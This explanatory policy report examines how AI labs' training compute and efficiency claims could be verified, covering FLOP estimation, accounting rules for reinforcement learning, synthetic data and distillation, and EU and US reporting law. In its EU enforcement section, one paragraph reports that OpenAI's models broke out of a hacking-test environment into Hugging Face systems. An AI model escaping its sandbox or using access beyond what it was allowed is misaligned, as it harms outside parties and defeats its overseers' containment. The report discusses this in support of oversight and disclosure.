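# Third-party verification of AI labs' training compute and efficiency claims

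## What does a lab claim when it states its training compute or efficiency?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Labs, the companies that build the most capable models, sometimes publish a figure for it. They sometimes also state how much more efficient their newer methods are, meaning that the same amount of arithmetic produces a better model. Legislators have written compute figures into law, labs have written them into their own safety policies, and several proposals for slowing AI development would limit or ration compute. Almost all of the published figures come from the labs themselves. Third-party verification is a check by someone other than the lab that gives grounds for believing a claim beyond the lab's word.

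Compute attracts this attention because it is the most tangible input to a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs: data, algorithms (the methods that turn data into a trained model) and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but compute at the largest scale requires power-intensive data centres with thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues concluded that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is a fair description of a data centre full of chips, but it is less obviously true of a single training run inside one, and it does not apply to algorithms.

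### Two ways to count

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition together. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its public database of AI models, counts the pair as two FLOP, to match the way chipmakers usually state speeds. A lab that counted the pair as one would report half as much compute for the same work. FLOP, an amount of computation, is also easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed.

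An older guide, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, describes the usual measure as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. Experts disagree about which computations to include, so a figure means little unless the lab says which ones it counted.

One way to get the figure starts from the model. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to produce a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence the standard approximation:

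**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The size given in a press release can be a poor guide to training compute if the model is a mixture of experts. Each token passes through only some parts of such a model, so the formula counts only the parameters that are active for a given token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 400 billion of them on each token therefore takes about as much compute per training token as an ordinary model with 400 billion.

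The number 6 is a simplification because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, but leaving it out usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, tests the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published unusually full details. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation that accounts for the lengths of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

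The other way starts from the hardware:

**training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum on the manufacturer's datasheet. For Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, it is close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and typically about double that with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a training run achieves. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips.

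Take a made-up lab that trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Counting from the model:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The lab used 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, for 52 days, which is about 4.5 million seconds. Counting from the hardware:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (4.5 × 10^6) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The two answers match because the example was built that way. In practice, an outsider might know the number of chips and the dates but have to guess the utilisation. A guess of 30% gives 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a guess of 50% gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the outsider also assumes 16-bit numbers when the lab used 8-bit ones, the answer could be off by a further factor of two.

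Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even where researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They also stress that both methods only approximate the number of operations, because details of the chips' software and instruction sets affect the true count, and they suggest that regulators allow a margin of error. An honest lab's figure may therefore be correct only to within some tolerance and under a particular counting rule.

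Comparing the two results is a concordance check. It makes careless or lazy understatement harder, because a lab that wants to understate its total has to lower two sets of inputs consistently. But the lab usually supplies both sets, and Erben and colleagues concede that such a check would not detect fraudulent reporting.

### How far the computation goes

Two labs can each spend 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and end up with models of very different quality, because one has better methods. The usual way to put a number on the difference is to ask how much compute the better method saves. This requires a baseline, an older or public training method to serve as the standard of comparison. The efficiency multiplier is then

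**efficiency multiplier = compute the baseline needs ÷ compute the new method needs**

where both methods reach the same performance. If the baseline needs three times as much compute to get there, the multiplier is 3. Researchers also call this quantity a compute multiplier or a compute-equivalent gain.

Multiplying the two figures together gives effective compute, the amount that the baseline method would have needed to produce the same model quality:

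Training compute: 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
Effective compute with a multiplier of 3: 3 × 3.6 × 10^25 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The figure of 1.1 × 10^26 operations is effective compute, so it describes a hypothetical training run rather than operations that chips performed in a data centre. Effective compute is stated in the same unit as training compute, but it is a different kind of claim and is harder to check.

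An efficiency multiplier also depends on the scale and the baseline used for the comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the multiplier as a function of scale. If the old method uses an amount of compute C, the new one matches its performance with C/f(C), and the multiplier that people quote is the value of f at one particular C. The paper's experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The paper also shows that progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another. A lab that claims to be "three times more efficient" must therefore state the baseline and the scale for the claim to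 have a definite meaning.

Labs have a commercial reason to say little more than that. The blog post *Compute Multipliers* estimates that, for a company with 4,000 chips at $25,000 each, a method that is 5% more efficient is worth about $5 million in hardware, and probably a little more, because adding chips to a cluster brings overheads that a better algorithm does not. The post also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts proprietary compute multipliers among the company's most valuable secrets.

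Anthropic has nonetheless tied safety commitments to effective compute. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments since replaced by later versions, called for a full round of safety testing when a model reached at least four times the effective compute of the last model to go through one. A lab could reach that threshold with four times the compute and unchanged methods, with the same compute and an efficiency multiplier of 4, or by doubling both. The policy defined a K-fold increase as an improvement in performance equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute. Anthropic would therefore work backwards from test results rather than multiply two known quantities. A footnote called the measurement "an open research question". Anthropic had already used the measure in 2024, when it announced that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet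 model fell short of the fourfold threshold.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose. It counts a doubling of the rate of progress as one sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development dramatically. In its example of a normal year, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of about 81 times. Anyone who wanted to confirm or dispute such a doubling would need both the compute and efficiency figures.

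### Amount, completeness and efficiency

Suppose the lab in the example announces that it trained its new model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that it did no other large run this year, and that its methods are three times as efficient as last year's. These are three separate claims, and good evidence for one gives very little support to the others.

A claim about the amount of compute in a declared run is the easiest kind to check, because the run leaves evidence such as payments for chips, scheduled hours, utilisation logs and the finished model's parameter count. A checker who can see enough of this evidence can redo the calculations above.

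Completeness, the claim that the lab has left nothing out, depends on everything else the lab did, so even perfect records of the declared run cannot establish it. If the lab has access to 100,000 chips and the declared run used 20,000, the other 80,000 could have performed 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP over the same 52 days at the same utilisation, four times as much as the declared run. To rule out an undeclared run, a checker needs some account of all the chips the lab could have used, including rented ones. Erben and colleagues therefore treat under-reporting and undeclared runs as separate problems. For undeclared runs, they turn to measures such as mapping the world's large computing clusters and requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers.

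To measure efficiency, somebody has to run the baseline method, or extrapolate from smaller runs of it, and compare the results, because chip-hour logs and chip inventories don't show how much compute a different method would have needed. Even an accurate and complete compute count can still miss a large advance. For example, with an efficiency multiplier of 3, a lab could have matched last year's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model using only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

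How much each of these matters depends on why someone is asking. For legal thresholds, the amount of compute matters most. The EU's AI Act, for instance, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The example is well above that threshold, which does not take the multiplier into account.

Judging whether a lab has advanced the frontier, meaning the best that any lab can do, involves considering efficiency. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in certain situations, for instance if it has built or is about to build a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, and cannot yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It adds that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a situation has arisen. Trustworthy figures for competitors' compute and efficiency would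 provide some of that information.

Promises to slow down have lately become the most pressing reason to verify these claims. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Soon afterwards, *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested that companies might have to spend, for example, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on openly published safety research, with auditors inside the companies to check the split. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further, proposing an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of training. They make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust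 each other.

One promise of this kind is already in force. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include auditing and limits on the pace of development. He also wrote that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large mass of data. An outsider verifying the delay would have to check completeness, because the claim is that a certain run is not taking place. In six weeks, even the modest cluster in the example could perform 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The lab could also improve its efficiency during the delay. If its methods improve threefold in a year, as in the illustration in Anthropic's policy, six weeks of continued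 research would raise its multiplier by about 14%, and the delayed run would start from a better position than the original one.

### Self-report, estimate, audit and proof

Training compute figures can rest on very different kinds of support, and the number alone doesn't show which kind. A self-report is the lab's own statement, which no outside party has checked. It may well be accurate, since labs have good reason to keep careful records of such a large expense. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

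An estimate is a figure that an outsider calculates from public information, usually with one of the two formulas. Epoch AI grades its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that it has 90% confidence that the true value lies within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31, respectively. For a model estimated at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a "likely" grade gives a range of 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^26, which spans the European threshold. The grades measure uncertainty in the calculation. Epoch AI grades an entry "confident" when a lab reports all the details directly, so a self-report can receive the best grade even though nobody has tested whether it is true.

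In an audit, an outsider examines material the public cannot see, such as logs, invoices or the training code, and reports a conclusion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that this requires some access and trust. The lab has to trust the auditor with its secrets, and everyone else has to trust that the auditor is competent and independent and that the lab handed over complete material. The board also lists protection for whistleblowers, whose testimony can confirm or contradict the lab's account.

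A proof here is meant to reduce the need for that trust by using cryptography or special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about some data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In principle, a lab could prove how much it computed without showing anyone its model or methods. Such a proof establishes only the statement its designers wrote down, so even a flawless proof that a declared run took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would not show what the lab's other 80,000 chips were doing.

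## Which computations count toward the total?

There is no settled standard for what counts as training compute, whereas financial auditors have accounting standards that define income and costs in advance. Even with perfect records of every job on every chip in a lab, an auditor could not determine whether a model took more than 10^25 FLOP until someone decided which jobs to count toward that model.

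A hypothetical lab uses 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a model and 0.4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It uses another 0.2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Pretraining alone falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the three together come to 1.4 × 10^25, which exceeds it.

### Parameters, capabilities or the whole project

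In their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben and colleagues count by default any computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters of the final, deployed model. In doubtful cases, a computation counts if it directly updates those parameters or if it creates inputs that are specific to this model because they depend on its current state. So that labs don't have to track small items, they would let a lab leave out operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

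The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, as a general rule, a company should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute a developer uses to develop a model, with a few exemptions. They worry mainly about gaming, because a narrow definition gives developers a reason to move work into exempt categories. They criticize the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for this reason, since it leaves out discarded branches of development. Erben and colleagues started from the same guidance.

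### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model first generates answers, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and is then trained on them, which takes about 6. If the lab trained on every answer exactly once, generation would account for a quarter of the compute.

In practice, the share of reinforcement learning compute used to write answers can be much higher, because the model learns nothing from some of them. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model from the information company Thomson Reuters, gives one reason. Its training method compares several answers to the same question, so if they all get the same score, the group contributes nothing to the update. Suppose the invented lab generates nine tokens for every one it learns from. For each token it learns from, writing then takes 18 FLOP per parameter and learning takes 6, so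 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP of its reinforcement learning went to writing answers and only 0.1 × 10^25 to updating weights.

Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, an older system, learned the board game Go by playing against itself and searching through possible continuations before each move. By Erben and colleagues' figures, generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They include self-play in the total because the positions it produced depended on the model's state at the time.

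All three standards therefore count the writing of answers, at least in outline, but their wording is open to dispute. Erben and colleagues also let a lab exclude operations whose outputs never feed into an update. A lab could claim that this covers the eight in nine tokens it discarded, which would cut the invented model's total under their rule from 1.2 × 10^25 to about 0.93 × 10^25. The Commission also has a second, narrower definition for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models. It covers compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which a strict reader might take to exclude the writing of answers altogether.

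The scoring also takes compute, since another model often does it. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run such a grader but not the compute used to train it. The Commission also exempts training reward models, but its list of exemptions doesn't cover running them.

### Synthetic data

One of the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that belong in the cumulative total. The European Commission accordingly tells companies to count the compute used to generate their synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes the compute used for rejected samples. If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

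Erben and colleagues instead recommend excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that synthetic data keeps its value outside the training run, since a lab can store it, sell it or train a quite different model on it. Generating it therefore resembles putting together an ordinary dataset, which nobody counts toward the total. They add that a lab that makes its own data should not have a higher total than one that buys similar data. Synthetic data compute is also hard to verify, because an auditor who looks at a dataset can hardly tell which parts a model wrote, which model it was, or how many samples the lab rejected. They acknowledge that the recital points toward counting this compute.

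The practical difficulty is real for purchased data but much weaker for data that a lab generates on its own chips, since those jobs should appear in its records. Generating data can also take a lot of compute. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes small language models trained entirely on synthetic text. Across the whole project, generating text took 10,804 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), and training took 4,936. These figures exclude the compute used for the team's 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

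PleIAs published the resulting dataset, so under the Commission's rule the compute used to generate it would not count. If the company had kept the data private, it would have had to count at least the 6,145 GPU-hours that went into the final version. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason makes sense for a lab that downloads the data, but less for the lab that made it. Casper and colleagues also exempt free, open resources, but only those from others. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within, for example, six months before the project began. Otherwise a lab could publish a half-finished model and then leave the compute used to train it out of the total.

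### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The lab uses compute to train the teacher, run it and train the student. Erben and colleagues count the compute for running the teacher when its outputs are tailored to the student, but not the compute for training it. They list distillation among the problems that need more work. The Commission also leaves out the teacher's training, while Casper and colleagues would include it. If the invented model had learned from an in-house teacher that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, their rule would add all of that to the student's total.

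Their example of an incomplete total is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. They say the model owed much of its ability to distillation from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose training was not included in that figure. Researchers routinely leave out the computation used to train the teacher model, and often say so. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), which aims to improve distillation by preparing the teacher first, reports 16.42 GPU-hours for the student trained with its method. It states that this number excludes the teacher's own reinforcement learning and the generation of text to prepare the teacher.

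The Commission's position is less clear than its list of exemptions suggests. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it treats everything a company does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one reason a model's boundaries are hard to draw. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as attributing the original model's compute to its distilled versions. An auditor could defend either reading, and the resulting totals could differ by a factor of ten or more when a small student model is distilled from a very large teacher.

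### Failed runs and safety work

Labs try many things that never reach the final model. The academic paper *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) states that its reported experiments took about 6,500 GPU-hours and that the whole project, including pilots and abandoned runs, took roughly 10,000. At Thomson Reuters, the final training run cost less than $450,000, while development as a whole cost about $40 million. The $40 million includes staff and outside experts, so it does not measure compute, but Chen and colleagues say most of it went to reusable research, infrastructure and experimentation.

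Erben and colleagues exclude discarded branches because, they argue, these advance the field in general rather than one model. The Commission likewise exempts experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them. Casper and colleagues count such work, and point to labs that train several models and keep the best. That case is awkward for the Commission, because its reasoning about the 100 samples would seem to apply equally when a lab does ten training runs and keeps one. But counting all research would force an auditor to decide which model each experiment was for, when one experiment may inform several. Casper and colleagues accept that some of these decisions will stay ambiguous.

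If every computation counts, a lab near a threshold has a reason to skimp on safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided that it does not also improve the model's capabilities. The lab would have to justify each exemption in writing. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because the same techniques often make a model more capable and the line is hard to draw. The Commission exempts safety tests but not safety training. Casper and colleagues' exemption would be easier to justify if safety training usually took a large share of compute. Where it takes 1% or 2%, the exemption lowers a lab's total only slightly, and auditors still have to make a difficult judgement about which work qualifies.

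### Models built on other models

Under the Commission's rules, the compute a company uses to keep training its own model after release counts toward the same total. The invented lab could release its model after pretraining, at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and cross the threshold months later through reinforcement learning.

When one company further trains another's model, as Thomson Reuters did with the freely downloadable Qwen3.5-397B, the Commission treats the second company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the second company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models in its systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for all others. For example, if a model outside that class took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is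 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a company that knows this figure, but about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 60 times lower, for one that neither knows nor can estimate it.

The standards also differ on how to count combined models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that are joined into a single mixture of experts. They recommend counting only the largest component, which gives a total of 10^25 FLOP, although they admit that a lab could hide compute this way. The Commission counts the compute behind all the combined weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

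### Low-precision arithmetic

Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, and so does the Commission. Erben and colleagues argue that two models trained with the same number of operations end up almost equally capable even if one used lower-precision numbers. If a lab doubles its chips' speed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, the 8-bit operations still count in full, so the lab reaches a threshold in about half the time.

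Erben and colleagues depart from this principle for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with very simple operations. They suggest that the usual 6 FLOP per parameter and token could fall to 0.16, but they derive this number from the energy the operations use, not from how many operations there are. With that figure, the hypothetical model's pretraining compute would fall from 0.8 × 10^25 to about 0.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

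### One model, several totals

The table shows the invented model's training compute under each of the three standards, in units of 10^25 FLOP, assuming that the lab kept its synthetic data private.

| Item | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Writing answers in reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Updating weights in reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
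| Generating synthetic data | excluded | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Training an in-house teacher | excluded | excluded | counted |
| Failed runs | excluded | excluded | counted |
| Training purely for safety | counted | counted | exempt |
| **Total** | **1.2** | **1.4** | **1.4 plus any teacher and failed runs** |

All three totals are above the threshold. A lab that reported only its pretraining would fall below it, at 0.8, as would a lab that added only the weight updates from reinforcement learning, at 0.9.

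The Commission accepts an estimate if the company, in its best judgement, thinks it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the hypothetical lab published its synthetic data, its true total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and it could report 0.93 × 10^25 and stay within the margin. If it kept the data private, its true total would be 1.4 × 10^25, and the lowest acceptable report would be about 1.08 × 10^25. Publishing a dataset could therefore determine whether an honest underestimate falls below the threshold.

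Under the guidelines, a company notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold should give the total to two significant figures and describe how it estimated it. Casper and colleagues want an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption. Such a report would suit an auditor better, because the auditor could certify the amount of each item and regulators with different rules could add up the items they count.

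## What must labs report by law, and is it checked?

The EU requires labs to tell a regulator how much compute they used to train their largest models. The US federal government has had no such requirement since January 2025. California and New York use a compute threshold to decide which companies must publish safety information, but those companies don't have to publish the compute figure. Labs calculate their own compute under all of these laws, and none of the laws requires anyone to check the result.

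### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide to place a model in this class, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Companies with models in this class must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

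Article 52 gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold, or after the company learns that it will. The lab in the earlier example knew roughly how large its run would be when it set aside its 20,000 chips. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". Notice can therefore fall due at the planning stage, when a lab has no logs to count and has to estimate its compute. If the two weeks started only when the model reached the threshold, the Commission might not hear of the example run until it was more than half finished. At 40% utilisation, the lab's chips perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run passes 10^25 FLOP on the fifteenth of its 52 days. Erben and colleagues also suggest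 notification when a lab commits resources to pretraining, though they think the rules should be clearer about how certain a lab must be that it will cross the threshold.

The company can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end if the Commission accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A dishonest lab would have little need for this procedure, because it could avoid notifying anyone by counting its compute as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

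For a model just below the threshold, the most useful provision is Article 53, which requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists the contents, including the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the energy consumption. The company must keep this documentation up to date but hands it over only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. So the AI Office may never see a figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

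Models released under free and open-source licences are also exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. A lab that understated the compute used to train an open model could avoid both the notification and the duty to document the figure. Outsiders could still download the model and count its parameters, but they would need another source for the number of training tokens.

### How to estimate, and how closely

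The Commission lets companies estimate their compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture, the two approaches described at the beginning, and the 30% margin of error applies to both. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* adds that companies must keep a record of the method they used.

Letting labs choose the method is convenient for them but makes their estimates harder to check. A concordance check needs an estimate from each method, but a company that chooses the architecture-based one can submit a notification without its chip-hours or utilisation, so the Commission would have to request them. It would make sense to require both sets of inputs from the start, since any lab that has trained a model this large already has them.

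These guidelines are not binding, but Article 53 of the Act lets the Commission set binding methods of measurement and calculation through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), so that companies' documentation is "comparable and verifiable". If it did, a lab would find it harder to defend an unusually low compute count as a reasonable reading of the rules.

### What the Commission can demand

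Article 91 allows the Commission to request a company's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. This power matters most for verifying training compute, because the Commission could request scheduling logs, invoices or the number of training tokens and compare them with the reported total. Under Article 101, a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

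If the information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an application programming interface (API, a connection through which software can query the model) or other technical means, including source code. Such an evaluation works well for finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but it is a poor check on compute because answers to test questions don't reveal how many tokens the model learned from. Source code would help more, especially alongside the logs, because it shows what a training job was supposed to do. Neither article, as adopted in 2024, provides for entering a data centre.

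The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026. In the intervening year, the AI Office offered to work with companies that had signed the voluntary code of practice and to treat them as acting in good faith if they hadn't yet implemented all of it. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an annotated guide to a later amending law, lists further enforcement powers for the AI Office among that law's changes.

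The AI Office has received at least one serious disclosure from a lab, though not about compute. In July 2026, during an in-house test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office and the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The victim of such an incident may notice it, but nobody outside the lab is likely to notice that a training run took 40% more compute than the lab reported. The Act also doesn't require the Commission to announce that it has requested a company's records, so the public may not learn whether the Commission has ever tested a reported figure.

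### An old threshold

Legislators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when very few models had used that much. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, which it can do through a delegated act without reopening the whole law. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on the matter in September 2025.

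In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on MLex's account of an internal note. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The threshold appears to be unchanged.

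Raising the threshold would give the AI Office fewer models to supervise and more time to check each one, but it would also exclude some large models. At 10^26 FLOP, the figure American legislators have preferred, the hypothetical lab's model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer qualify on compute alone.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States once had a broader reporting scheme than the EU has now. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. A company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to inform the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures, who held the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on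 biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a lab couldn't avoid reporting by changing the number format.

Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast connections between its machines. The order did not specify a numerical precision, so reaching the threshold takes around 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, or 50,000 at their 8-bit peak speed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster right at the threshold needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, enough to train a reportable model.

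As the third part of the scheme, the order directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that rented their computing power to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department worked out a better definition, this meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

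With reports on runs, clusters and customers, officials could have started to check whether the reports were complete. If a company had reported a cluster of 100,000 chips but no training run above the threshold, the Commerce Department would have had good reason to ask what the chips were being used for. The answer might well have been innocent, since labs also need many chips to serve their customers. Under the AI Act, the question might never come up, because companies have to report models but not clusters.

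In January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to require reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. That September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would have to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster above the reporting threshold for clusters, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. They would have 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. A company that had reported such activity but later had none would have to confirm that it had none every quarter for seven quarters.

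Such a confirmation is still a self-report, but it is useful because it commits the company to the specific claim that there was no undeclared run. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, and an employee who knows of such a run can contradict the claim. The Defense Production Act also allows the government to inspect a company's books, records and premises. That power could have supported an audit, but the proposed rule relied on reports and follow-up questions.

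President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Another order that month, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded one. The Commerce Department had not finalised either the reporting rule or the rule for cloud companies.

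### From compute to classified tests

The Trump administration's own process for frontier models is based on cyber capabilities rather than compute. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute figure. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

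Participation is formally voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but industry representatives objected that this would slow releases.

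The order gives no reason for using benchmarks rather than compute, but a government that mainly worries about hacking has good reasons to do so. A test measures hacking ability directly, so it can detect a model that became dangerous through better methods rather than more compute. Officials can also run the test themselves instead of trusting the lab's arithmetic. But they can test only a model that already exists in some form, whereas a lab can estimate compute before training starts. Because the tests are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA applies the same standard to every company. The approach also doesn't help anyone verify a slowdown, since a cyber test doesn't measure how much a lab is training.

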